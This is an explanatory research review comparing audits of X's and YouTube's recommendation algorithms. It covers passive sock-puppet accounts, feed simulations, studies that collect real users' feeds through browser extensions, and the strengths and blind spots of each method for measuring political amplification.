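Each simulated user logged in once a day for 15 days. The program gathered everything the followed accounts had posted or retweeted in the previous 18 hours and arranged it into two feeds. One showed the newest posts first, and the other ranked posts by the predicted chance of a like plus the predicted chance of a retweet. Neither feed showed the same author twice in a session. The program drew the number of posts read in each session from the volunteers' own sessions, capped at 100, with a median of 30.

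Both feeds draw on the same posts, so any difference between them comes from the ranking. But unlike passive accounts, which have no engagement history, the simulated users have a fixed one, and the models' inputs include whose posts they last liked and retweeted.

### The number of follows

Bartley and colleagues had found that Twitter's algorithmic feed showed older posts than the chronological one. In the simulation, the size of this gap depended heavily on the audit's settings. The table gives the median age of posts in minutes.

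| Setting | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 follows | 166 | 287 |
| Realistic numbers of follows | 47 | 271 |
| 10 posts per session | 25 | 269 |
| 50 posts per session | 67 | 271 |

The number of follows hardly changes the ranked feed. Almost all the variation is in the chronological feed, because an account with few follows has to go further back in time to fill a session. The rule against repeating authors exaggerates this, since 30 posts then require 30 different authors. The gap between the feeds was about two hours for accounts with 10 to 100 follows and nearly four hours for accounts with realistic numbers of follows. If Twitter's ranking had worked like the simulated one, Bartley and colleagues' accounts, with 55 to 59 follows, would have shown only a little over half the gap that typical users experienced.

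Inequality between followed accounts also rose with the number of follows in both feeds, partly because users see a limited number of posts. Someone who follows 1,000 accounts and reads 30 posts a day for 15 days sees 450 posts, so at least 550 accounts never appear. If the Gini coefficient counts those accounts as zeros, it will be at least 0.55, however fair the ranking is. Coefficients from audits with different numbers of follows are therefore not comparable.

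For a comparison of the two feeds, the paper's other measure, perplexity, is more useful. It is the effective number of authors in a feed,

PP = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the share of posts by author i. Four authors with equal shares give a perplexity of 4. If one has 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, it falls to about 2.6. With realistic session lengths, perplexity was 29.8 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and the ratio between them fell further as the number of follows grew. An audit with few follows will therefore tend to understate how much ranking narrows the range of authors. One sentence in the paper's results says the opposite, but its figures and its discussion both support this reading.

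Bouchaud and Ramaciotti write that three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts and a third follow more than a thousand. The accounts in the 2022 midterm audit were reasonably realistic by this standard. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* reports that they followed 7,693 different users between them, or at least 385 each on average. The partisan accounts in the 2024 audit followed only 14. The simulation can't show how following so few accounts affected the 2024 results, because it contains no out-of-network posts.

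### The length of a session

Short sessions made the ranked feed look more different from the chronological feed. With only the top ten posts, its perplexity was 40.0 percent below that of the chronological feed, compared with 29.8 percent for realistic sessions. Inequality between authors depended less on session length. The Gini coefficient was higher for what users saw than for what followed accounts posted. In sessions of 50 posts, it was 35.6 percent higher in the ranked feed and 30.7 percent higher in the chronological feed, a difference of 4.9 percentage points. With realistic session lengths, the figures were 38.9 and 33.5 percent, a difference of 5.4 points.

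This is reassuring about the audits that saved about 50 posts from each feed. A session of 50 posts is longer than nearly three quarters of the volunteers' sessions, but the extra posts seem to do little harm to a comparison between feeds.

The 2024 audit of X went much deeper. Ye and colleagues saved 500 to 700 posts per session and weighted them by rank. With their exponential weights for a feed of 500, the share of the total weight that falls on the first k posts is

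(1 − e^(−0.0120k)) / (1 − e^(−6))

For k = 30 this is 0.302/0.998, or about 30 percent. *Auditing the audits* gives a distribution of session lengths, which can be used to calculate the positions of the posts that volunteers saw.

| Position in the feed | Share of posts seen by volunteers | Share of weight in the 2024 audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 65% | 30% |
| 31 to 100 | 35% | 40% |
| After 100 | left out | 30% |

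The volunteers' column omits the 2.6 percent of sessions that went beyond 100 posts, so the true share in the last row is above zero but probably well below 30 percent. Under the weighting, half of all readers reach the 58th post, but only about a fifth of the volunteers' sessions went that far.

The 2024 audit's exposure figures therefore describe someone who scrolls much further than these volunteers. This could change its conclusions if the top of the feed differs from the rest. If X puts its highest-scoring posts first, the posts further down are probably less personalised, and including them would understate how much X amplifies like-minded posts for most people. Ye and colleagues recorded every post's rank, so they could check this by repeating the analysis with only the first 30 posts. The volunteers are also an imperfect standard, because the add-on recorded desktop sessions and people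 may scroll further on a phone.

### One average or several groups

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested how political results depend on the way an audit groups users. They used two measures of amplification for any set of posts, such as those by one party's politicians:

reach amplification = (users shown at least one of the posts in the ranked feed / users shown at least one in the chronological feed) − 1

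impression amplification = (times the posts appeared in the ranked feed / times they appeared in the chronological feed) − 1

Reach can fall while impressions rise. Among far-left users, posts by members of parliament from the left-wing party LFI had 9.7 percent less reach in the ranked feed but 34.4 percent more impressions. This happens when a ranking shows posts to fewer people but shows each of them more posts. If 90 users see two posts each in the chronological feed and 81 users see three each in the ranked feed, reach falls by 10 percent while impressions rise from 180 to 243, or 35 percent. The 2022 midterm audit counted sessions with at least one election rumour, which is closer to measuring reach, so it could have missed an increase concentrated in a few sessions.

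Across all simulated users, right-wing politicians gained more from the ranking than left-wing ones, and posts by far-right members of parliament appeared 69.6 percent more often than in the chronological feed. But splitting the users by their own politics showed that the ranking mostly favoured posts close to the user's own views. Far-left users, for example, saw 42.2 percent more posts from Communist members and 30.8 percent fewer from the centrist LREM.

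A ranking that treats both sides alike can still amplify one side's politicians more than the other's. Suppose that, compared with a chronological feed, it shows all users 50 percent more posts from politicians on their own side and 30 percent fewer from the other side. If right-wing users account for 80 percent of right-wing politicians' impressions in the chronological feed, those politicians gain 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 30 = 34 percent overall. If left-wing users account for only 60 percent of left-wing politicians' impressions, those politicians gain 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 30 = 18 percent. The ranking appears to favor the right only because right-wing politicians have a more one-sided audience.

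Passive audits that group accounts by follow network largely avoid this mistake. The mistake also can't explain the rightward shift that Duskin and colleagues found in 2022, because that shift appeared within each group, including the left-leaning accounts. A ranking that only favoured posts matching an account's politics should have moved those accounts to the left.

An audit that separates users into groups can still mislead if it uses only one political scale. Far-left users in the simulation saw 102.4 percent more posts from members of parliament at position 9 on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also scored politicians and users on hostility to elites, and on that scale these politicians were close to the far-left users. On the left-right scale alone, the ranking would appear to expose the far left to its opponents. The 2022 audit's score, which runs from −1 to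 1, would record such posts simply as a move to the right.

### What the simulation leaves out

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not try to reproduce Twitter's recommender. Their ranking gives likes and retweets equal weight and ignores replies, which counted for far more than either in the code Twitter published. It also leaves out posts from accounts the user does not follow. The simulated amplification of politicians ranged from 11.8 to 107.8 percent, whereas Twitter's own researchers had reported more than 100 percent throughout in an experiment on real users. The simulation is therefore better evidence about which settings matter than about how large their effects are on X.

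The simulation also has no feedback loops: each session is independent, so a like on Monday has no effect on Tuesday's feed. This is a reasonable simplification for testing follow counts and session lengths, and it resembles the passive design, in which the account's own behaviour never changes the feed. But the simulation can't show how far a passive account's feed would drift from that of a user who starts out the same and then likes things. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) describes a simulator that includes such a loop. A neural network learns from what the simulated users do, its recommendations influence whom they connect with, and the new connections affect what it learns next. The simulator is meant for testing platform designs, but the same approach could test audits.

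Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could test passivity more simply by removing each user's past likes and retweets from their models' inputs, retraining the models, and comparing the resulting feeds with the originals. Each user would still follow the same accounts, so the difference would show how much a missing history changes a feed under this ranking.

### The amplification paradox

Several audits of YouTube found that bots following the site's recommendations reached increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. Studies of real people's browsing found that recommendations were not the main route to extreme videos, which people often reached from other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a small model to show how both findings can be true.

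The model has 600 users, arranged from left to right, and 600 items. Of the items, 200 are in the centre, 125 each on the left and right, and 75 each on the far left and far right. Each item has a utility for each user, which is how much that user values it. Far-right items have high utility for a small group at one end and very little for everyone else.

The recommender knows nothing about politics. It finds the ten users whose histories most resemble those of user i and scores item j by

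score(i, j) = Σₖ cos(i, k)·sₖⱼ / Σₖ cos(i, k)

where cos(i, k) is the similarity between the histories of users i and k, and sₖⱼ is 1 if user k has consumed the item and 0 otherwise. With three neighbours whose similarities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an item that the first and last have consumed scores 0.7. The user gets 20 recommendations and picks one, which joins the history and affects the next 20.

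Each user first makes about 60 choices according to their preferences, so that the recommender has some data. The researchers then erase one user's history, replace it with a single item and start again.

In one simulation, the user picks at random from the recommendations, like a bot that accepts whatever it gets. Recommendations of far-left and far-right items increase over time, regardless of the starting item. For a user who starts with a far-right item, the far-right share rises from about 13 percent at the first step to about 17 percent at the twentieth. This is a modest rabbit hole, since far-right items make up 12.5 percent of the catalogue. The share probably rises because the few people who consume a niche topic have very similar histories. Once the random user's history contains some of their items, these people become the user's closest neighbours, which leads to more recommendations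 from that niche.

In the other simulation, the user is more likely to pick items with higher utility. Users who start in the centre are rarely offered extreme items and rarely choose them. Those who start on the far right choose far-right items, but less often than they would if they could pick by preference from the whole catalogue. Compared with that unrestricted choice, the recommender reduces the consumption of extreme content, even though it leads a user who chooses at random towards such content.

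Ribeiro and colleagues compare what people consume with what they would have chosen themselves, whereas audits of X use a chronological feed as the baseline. Under the first standard, a topic can appear more often in an algorithmic feed than in a chronological one and still count as "deamplified" if the user would have chosen even more of it.

Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an "existence proof". It shows that the two sets of findings can be compatible, but doesn't establish that this is what happens on YouTube. They tried only one set of parameters, and preferences in the model never change, so it can't represent a user whom recommendations gradually radicalise. The result also depends on extreme content being niche, and they note that the same could happen with videos about Japanese carpentry. Election rumours may not have been niche among the people whom right-leaning accounts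 followed in 2022.

### Does the paradox apply to accounts that accept nothing?

The bias in the random simulation builds up because the recommender treats each arbitrary choice as a preference. A passive account on X makes no such choices. In the model, it would stay at the first step, with its follow list in place of the starting item, and get a new set of recommendations each time the feed loads. Ribeiro and colleagues consider audits appropriate for "single-round" interactions, and a passive audit is close to a series of these. Their main criticism therefore doesn't apply to a comparison of a passive account's two feeds.

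It does apply where an account accepts recommendations in some other way. On TikTok, an account that watches every video for the same length of time gives the recommender much the same information as a user who chooses at random. In the 2022 audit, half the accounts built their follow networks by accepting every suggestion in Twitter's "Who to Follow" box.

Those accounts did not drift towards niche material, however. Among the accounts that started with a Democrat, the typical suggested user had about 396,000 followers, compared with 22,000 for users found through retweets. Real followers of the same candidates followed similarly popular people, with around 421,000 followers. The pattern was similar for Republican candidates. Networks built from suggestions were also less partisan than those of the real followers. As Ribeiro and colleagues would expect, accepting every suggestion gave an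 unrealistic result, but it understated partisanship instead of exaggerating it, so the direction of the error evidently depends on the recommender.

YouTube may no longer fit the random simulation either. Hosseinmardi et al. (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared bots that reproduced real users' viewing with bots that followed fixed rules. On average, relying only on recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the users' own choices, and the difference was largest for heavy viewers of partisan videos.

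In response to Ribeiro and colleagues, Duskin and colleagues accept that automated accounts may not capture amplification properly if they ignore users' preferences. They say they instead measured the baseline recommendations for a given follow network.

This is a sound defence of the feed comparison, because the baseline is a real property of the recommender and the audit can measure it without a model of human choice. But measuring only the baseline limits what the audit can conclude. In the model, a passive account that started with a far-right item would show the 13 percent of the first step, but not the later rise to 17 percent under random choice, or what would happen under choice by preference.

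Duskin and colleagues go beyond this limit when they treat their results as evidence against the filter bubble, citing Ribeiro and colleagues in support. A filter bubble is supposed to develop as a recommender learns from a user's reactions, and these accounts never reacted. The audit can show that the feeds did not start out much more one-sided than the follow networks, but it cannot show whether they would have become so if the accounts had reacted.

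## How the feeds of real users compare

Unlike passive accounts, real users react to posts, and researchers can collect both of a person's feeds through a browser extension. Comparing the two feeds gives the same difference, D, that the 2022 midterm audit measured, but for accounts with an engagement history. If real users and passive accounts show similar differences on some measure, the missing history probably matters little for that measure. If they don't, the cause could be the history, the date, the baseline or the kind of person who volunteers.

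### Five papers and four groups of volunteers

Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension saved each person's algorithmic feed while an overlay hid the posts, and the researchers fetched the chronological feed directly from Twitter. Participants then rated the top ten posts of each feed in random order. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reanalyses these data by author, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

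In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment from the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. An extension also saved the first 100 posts of both feeds for 784 participants at the start and 599 at the end.

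Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, followed 243 people for three weeks in late 2023 and recorded 846,494 posts. In the first week they only observed. In the second week, their extension limited each person's home page to one of the two feeds, chosen at random, and in the third week it limited the page to the other feed.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues published the newest of these papers, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, in *PNAS* in August 2026. They collected both feeds from 715 Americans in September and October 2024, around the time Ye and colleagues started their passive audit.

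### Which findings match

The table compares changes from the chronological to the algorithmic feed, except in the last row, where the passive audit used balanced accounts as its baseline.

| Measure | Passive accounts | Real users | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Posts with any link fell from 51% to 18% (2020) | Posts with a news link fell from 7.5% to 1.6% (2023) | Agree |
| Political position, from −1 to 1 | 0.12 to the right for left-leaning accounts, 0.075 for right-leaning ones (2022) | 0.08 to the right for Democrats, 0.04 for Republicans and independents (2023) | Agree on direction |
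| Gap between the two sides on that scale | From 1.54 to 1.49 (2022) | From 0.94 to 0.90 (2023) | Agree that it hardly changed |
| Posts by politicians or officials | From 2.9% to 5.4% (2022) | From 4.8% to 5.1% (2023) | Conflict, but the categories differ |
| Reliability of linked sites | Low-quality share of links rose for left-leaning and neutral accounts (2022) | No significant difference (2023) | Different measures |
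| Like-minded material | More from like-minded strangers (2024) | Less from like-minded news sites (2023) | Different baselines and measures |

The loss of links is the best supported of these findings. It appears both in accounts with no likes and among people with years of them, so personal engagement history can't be the main cause. Gauthier and colleagues also found that posts by news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 percent of the feed. The preference for popular posts that Bartley and colleagues saw in 2020 also appears in the 2023 experiment, where the average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological one.

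The figures for real users' political position are converted from the share of political posts that were conservative, on a scale where a liberal post counts −1 and a conservative one 1. Among Democrats, that share rose from 5.4 to 9.3 percent, a shift of 0.078. Among Republicans and independents, it rose from 52.4 to 54.2 percent, a shift of 0.036. As in the 2022 audit, the shift was larger on the left. But about half of the posts in these users' feeds weren't political. If those count as zero, the average shift across all users shrinks to roughly 0.02, so an audit whose accounts follow mostly political people will probably overstate the tilt for an ordinary user.

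### Why right-leaning authors gained

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* tries to explain the tilt with the February 2023 data. The researchers matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones, then counted how many of the 376 saw each author in each feed. In the chronological feed, 94 people saw Elon Musk, compared with 179 in the algorithmic feed. Right-leaning authors as a group gained viewers among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

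A regression on 2,667 authors tested which traits were associated with gaining viewers. Authors whom Musk had replied to or reposted gained about 1.5 more viewers among the 376 participants than other authors did, and authors who posted more agitating material also gained viewers. After controlling for these traits, leaning right no longer made a difference relative to neutral authors, but leaning left was still associated with a loss.

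The result also doesn't show that politics played no part. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning authors, about twice the 48 expected if he had chosen without regard to politics, and with 28 left-leaning ones, about half the expected 55. If closeness to Musk raised an author's reach, it was one of the ways the right gained reach. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because Musk may have replied to people the algorithm was already promoting.

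### Where the studies seem to disagree

Wang and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed showed people less news from their own side than the chronological feed did. They had expected more, partly because of earlier sock-puppet audits. They multiplied each person's ideology, from −3 to 3, by the slant of each news site the person saw a link to, from −42 to 42. An extremely liberal user who sees a link to the New York Times, rated −8.13, scores (−3) × (−8.13) = 24.39, and a slightly conservative user who sees the same link scores −8.13. The average score was significantly higher in the chronological week, and the news sites were also more extreme that week.

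This finding seems compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that X amplified like-minded strangers, because it is based only on posts with news links. Fewer than one post in a hundred had such a link in the algorithmic week, so the measure leaves out nearly the whole feed, including any commentator who posts opinions without linking to an outlet. Gauthier and colleagues classified the posts themselves and found that the algorithm promoted political activists from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other. The best reading of the three studies together seems to be that the algorithmic feed contained less partisan news and more partisan activism.

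The findings on reliability may differ because the studies used different lists of sites. The 2022 audit counted links to sites that often fail fact-checks, while Wang and colleagues averaged a reliability score that covers 2,796 news sources. An obscure site that publishes false stories could be on the first list but not the second, and links to it would then not affect the average. Wang and colleagues describe news in the algorithmic feed as "slightly more reliable" in their abstract, but the difference was not significant.

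The findings on politicians are harder to reconcile. The 2022 audit found nearly twice as many of their posts in the algorithmic feed. In the 2023 experiment, the share of posts from official accounts barely changed, and in the February 2023 data, accounts with government verification lost viewers once the regression controlled for other traits. The audit covered candidates as well as officeholders, in the weeks around an election, and each of its accounts started by following a candidate. Those differences may be enough to explain the conflict. However, the company also changed a great deal between November and February, and none of the data cover both months.

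Studies have found opposite results even on which feed shows more authors. The algorithmic feed showed Bandy and Diakopoulos's accounts far more authors over a month, while the 376 matched participants saw an average of about 47 authors in the algorithmic feed and 85 in the chronological one. Part of the participants' gap may come from unequal numbers of posts in the two feeds, but the length of observation also matters. Over a month, a chronological feed keeps showing posts from the same followed accounts, while an algorithmic feed keeps adding accounts the user doesn't follow.

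### How much people read, and where

Passive audits usually save a fixed number of posts from each feed, but Wang and colleagues found that participants loaded on average 709 more posts in the algorithmic week than in the chronological one. Based on the totals, they loaded roughly 1,450 posts in the algorithmic week and 740 in the chronological week.

Reading twice as many posts doubles a person's total exposure to whatever an audit measures per post. In the 2022 audit, the share of sessions with an election rumour doubled for right-leaning accounts. If people with similar follow networks also read twice as much in the algorithmic feed, they would see about four times as many rumours there. This estimate is crude because it combines two samples from different years and assumes that the extra posts contain as many rumours as the first 50, but it shows that an audit with a fixed session length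 can greatly underestimate the difference in total exposure.

In the week without any intervention, participants saw an average of 1,306 posts, of which 66.6 percent came from outside the two feeds, in places such as profile pages, the Explore page and communities. The algorithmic feed supplied 24.0 percent and the chronological feed 9.4 percent. An audit account that only loads its home page misses the posts from outside the feeds. Some of these still depend on the recommender, since a post in For You may lead someone to open the author's profile and read more posts there. Wang and colleagues therefore counted posts from the whole site when they compared the two weeks, so their figures measure how having one feed or the other affects everything a person sees on the site, which is broader than D.

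### Posts that people say they don't want

Real users can also report what they think of a feed. Milli and colleagues found that posts in the algorithmic feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than posts in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed's posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Researchers using passive accounts could measure these differences too, because labels from GPT-4 showed a similar pattern to the participants' own ratings. But they couldn't learn that the posts made people feel worse about their opponents, or whether people wanted to see the posts.

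Participants slightly preferred the algorithmic feed's posts overall but were less likely to want its political posts, according to the published version of the paper. The researchers also built a third feed from the posts each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the person's existing views.

The 2026 *PNAS* study tested whether X promotes posts that express a user's own values. Epstein and colleagues used a standard list of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and security. Participants stated how much each value mattered to them, and an AI model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed. For each participant, the researchers ranked the values by how much they mattered to that person, how often they appeared in posts from followed accounts, and how much For You promoted posts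 expressing them. They then compared the first ranking with each of the other two using a rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | No difference between parties | No difference between parties | 0.302 |
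| Values that For You promotes | −0.229 | −0.041 | −0.150 |
| The same in a replication | −0.199 | 0.037 | – |

People follow accounts that share their values, and the algorithm then tends to favour the posts that fit those values least. The negative correlations are weak, and the correlation for Republicans was positive in the replication. The correlations also concern values, not dislike, although 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) summarises the study by saying that the algorithm "learns what you hate".

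Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause the mismatch. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts Democrats replied to did not, and X's published weights were much higher for replies than for likes. If Democrats argue with posts they object to, X may show them more such posts. But the evidence for this feedback loop is very limited. The researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies with labelled values, and replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement, or about 65 replies divided between supporters of different parties. The researchers call for a causal test.

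For such a test, a researcher could give each participant a passive account that follows the same people, then compare which of those people's posts X promotes to each account. If the passive account's feed shows the same mismatch, other users' engagement is enough to produce it. If only the participant's feed shows it, the participant's own reactions are the more likely cause, though other differences between the accounts could also contribute.

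The correlations above describe X's ranking in autumn 2024, and the company may have changed the mechanism since. After the study appeared, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but wrote that this was "no longer true". In his post, quoted by 404 Media, he wrote that X had given predicted replies a 15-fold boost on friends' posts the month before, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

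### The algorithm changes whom people follow

Before the 2023 experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people in both groups to one of the two feeds, so they could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately.

When people who started on the chronological feed were switched to the algorithmic one, 11.7 percent went on to follow at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on follows. People who left the algorithmic feed kept following the same accounts, including any that the algorithm had first shown them.

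An audit that fixes the follow network can't detect this effect. Let N₀ be the network a person would have after seven weeks on the chronological feed, and N₁ the network after seven weeks on the algorithmic one. With A for the algorithmic feed and C for the chronological feed, the full effect of the algorithm on some measure m is

m[A(N₁)] − m[C(N₀)] = (m[A(N₁)] − m[C(N₁)]) + (m[C(N₁)] − m[C(N₀)])

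A passive audit measures the first bracket, which is the difference between two feeds with the same follows. The second bracket is how much the chronological feed changes when the user follows different people. If an audit account's follow list is fixed, N₁ and N₀ are the same, so the second bracket is zero.

In the experiment, the algorithm seems to have had a larger effect by changing whom people followed than by choosing posts for a given set of follows. With the same follows, conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 9.0 points more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. On these figures, a passive audit would detect about a quarter of the full effect, 2.9 of 11.9 points.

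That fraction is very uncertain. The first figure is based on classifying posts, while the second is based on classifying authors and covers only people who began on the chronological feed. Those people were older and more often college-educated, and had chosen to leave the default setting. The margin of error around 9.0 runs from 2.6 to 15.5, and the number who followed any conservative account rose by only about ten people in a group of 270. Still, even the low end of the margin is nearly as large as the effect measured with a fixed network.

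The finding that follow networks explain most of what people see may also understate the algorithm's influence. Duskin and colleagues treat the network as the user's preference and compare it with the algorithm's contribution, so if recommendations influenced whom the user followed, some of the algorithm's effect is counted as the user's own. Copying follow lists from real people, as Bandy and Diakopoulos did, has the same problem, because the lists may already include years of recommendations. A passive audit could measure this effect by giving one account a real person's follow list from before a period on the algorithmic feed, and another account the same person's list from afterwards. It would also need the same pair of lists from people who had stayed on the chronological feed, to separate the algorithm's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

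A bot that accepts recommendations is not a substitute for a real user. The bots that accepted every suggestion in 2022 ended up with less partisan networks than those that grew their networks from retweets, whereas the people in the experiment, who chose a few of the many accounts they saw in their feeds, became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm on also moved an index of their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right, while switching it off had no comparable effect.

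### Replaying a real user's history

Hosseinmardi et al. argue that neither ordinary audits nor records of real viewing can show how much a recommender changes what people watch. A bot that follows YouTube's recommendations may end up with partisan videos, but the recommender has increased partisanship only if a similar person would have watched less partisan videos without it. Records of real viewing show what people chose, but not what they would have seen had they chosen differently.

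Their "counterfactual bots" start from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the researchers could examine. From it they selected 125 histories of 120 YouTube videos each. For every history, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. Then they diverged:

- The control bot watched the person's next 60 videos.
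- One bot always took the first recommendation in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the top 30 recommendations in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the top 15 on the home page.

The researchers define a user's preference as the average partisanship of the control bot's videos minus that of a rule-following bot's videos. For example, if the control bot averages 0.15 on a left-right scale and the home-page bot averages 0.05, the preference is 0.10. The measured preference was positive for all three rules and largest for the home page, so the recommendations were more moderate than the users' own viewing.

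The average is weighted toward a small, mostly far-right group. The researchers deliberately took 93 of the 125 histories from this group, which made up 1.12 percent of all histories, and the other 32 from the centre. The bots differed little for centrist users, whose histories made up about two thirds of the total, and the experiment included no left-leaning viewers. Subtracting the control also can't isolate preference completely, because the real person may have found some of those 60 videos through YouTube's recommendations.

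A second experiment tested how long past viewing affects recommendations. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a mostly far-right history and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos of the switch, however long the history. They faded more slowly on the home page, especially after the longer history. An account with no history may therefore be a fair stand-in for a real user in only some parts of a platform.

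The equivalent on X would be to copy a person's follows to two accounts, replay the person's likes on both, and then have one keep liking posts while the other stops. Comparing the account that stopped with an ordinary passive account would show what the past likes contribute, and comparing it with the active one would show what new likes add. However, replaying likes would mean publicly endorsing old posts, including any false ones, and building a realistic history would take time. The YouTube bots watched about 641,000 minutes of video, or 445 days.

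### Is a silent account a typical one?

Duskin and colleagues defend their passive accounts as "not out of the norm for typical users", and *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* goes slightly further, calling inactivity "the norm that we aim to replicate". Both base this on a median of zero posts a month among the least active 75 percent of users.

That figure comes from Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, which examined 917 public accounts from June to September 2021. The most active quarter produced 97 percent of all posts. The count leaves out likes, clicks and reading time. The word "lurker" can also mislead, because Pew's *5 facts about Twitter 'lurkers'* applies it to anyone who has averaged fewer than five posts a month, including people who post every week.

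Older figures support the defence better than the one the researchers cite. Pew Research Center (2019) studied a representative panel of American adults and compared the most active 10 percent with everyone else. According to Adweek's report on the study, the median user in the other 90 percent liked one post a month and wrote two. Newer data also support the defence for short periods. Epstein and colleagues tracked 1,023 people for a day and recorded only 149 of them liking, reposting or replying to labelled posts.

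Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues were more active. They reacted to 1.89 percent of posts, or about 66 posts per person over three weeks, although a few very active people may account for much of that average. All of them used Twitter in a desktop browser at least a few times a week, so they were probably keener than most users.

Occasional likes and posts add up over time. Someone who each month likes one post and writes two will have given the recommender 60 likes and 120 posts after five years, whereas a passive account will have given it none. Even people who never like anything can build up a long and informative history, because they click on posts, open profiles and linger on what interests them. Milli and colleagues note that by April 2023, Twitter's ranking model predicted whether a user would stay on a post for at least two minutes.

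The accounts in the 2022 audit were also unusual in following many people, at least 385 on average, while posting nothing. In Pew Research Center's data, the users who posted less followed 125 accounts, and the quarter who posted most followed 469.

Finally, active users visit more often, so their share of the posts read is larger than their share of users. Suppose 75 quiet people read 20 posts a day each and 25 active people read 100 each. The active quarter then accounts for 2,500 of the 4,000 posts read, or 62.5 percent. Passive accounts may therefore resemble most users but not the feeds in which most posts are read. Over a few weeks, they are a reasonable model of someone who rarely posts or likes, but they poorly represent the signals that person has given the platform over the years.

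### Who agrees to install the extension

Real-user studies rely on people who have agreed to let researchers observe them, and these people are not typical users either. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 68 percent were men, 62.5 percent leaned Democratic and 85 percent had some college education. The analysis included fewer than a third of the 822 people who started the study. In Milli and colleagues' sample, 76.7 percent leaned left. Epstein and colleagues matched their sample to national quotas for party, gender and ethnicity, but this does not correct for willingness to share a feed.

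Comparing two feeds of the same person removes part of the sampling bias, since a sample with too many Democrats has too many on both sides of the comparison. The average difference is still biased if the algorithm affects groups differently. The shifts were 0.078 for Democrats and 0.036 for Republicans and independents, so a sample that is 76.7 percent Democratic gives an average of 0.068, compared with 0.057 for an even split. Researchers can correct this small error by weighting, but they can't correct for traits they never measured, such as a taste for rumours, which may well make people less willing to install a university's software.

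The samples also favour people who use X in a desktop browser, because the extensions run there. People who use X only on a phone may scroll further and pause on more videos. The 2023 experiment left out new users, and the sample of Milli and colleagues also includes few of them, because participants had to follow at least 50 people.
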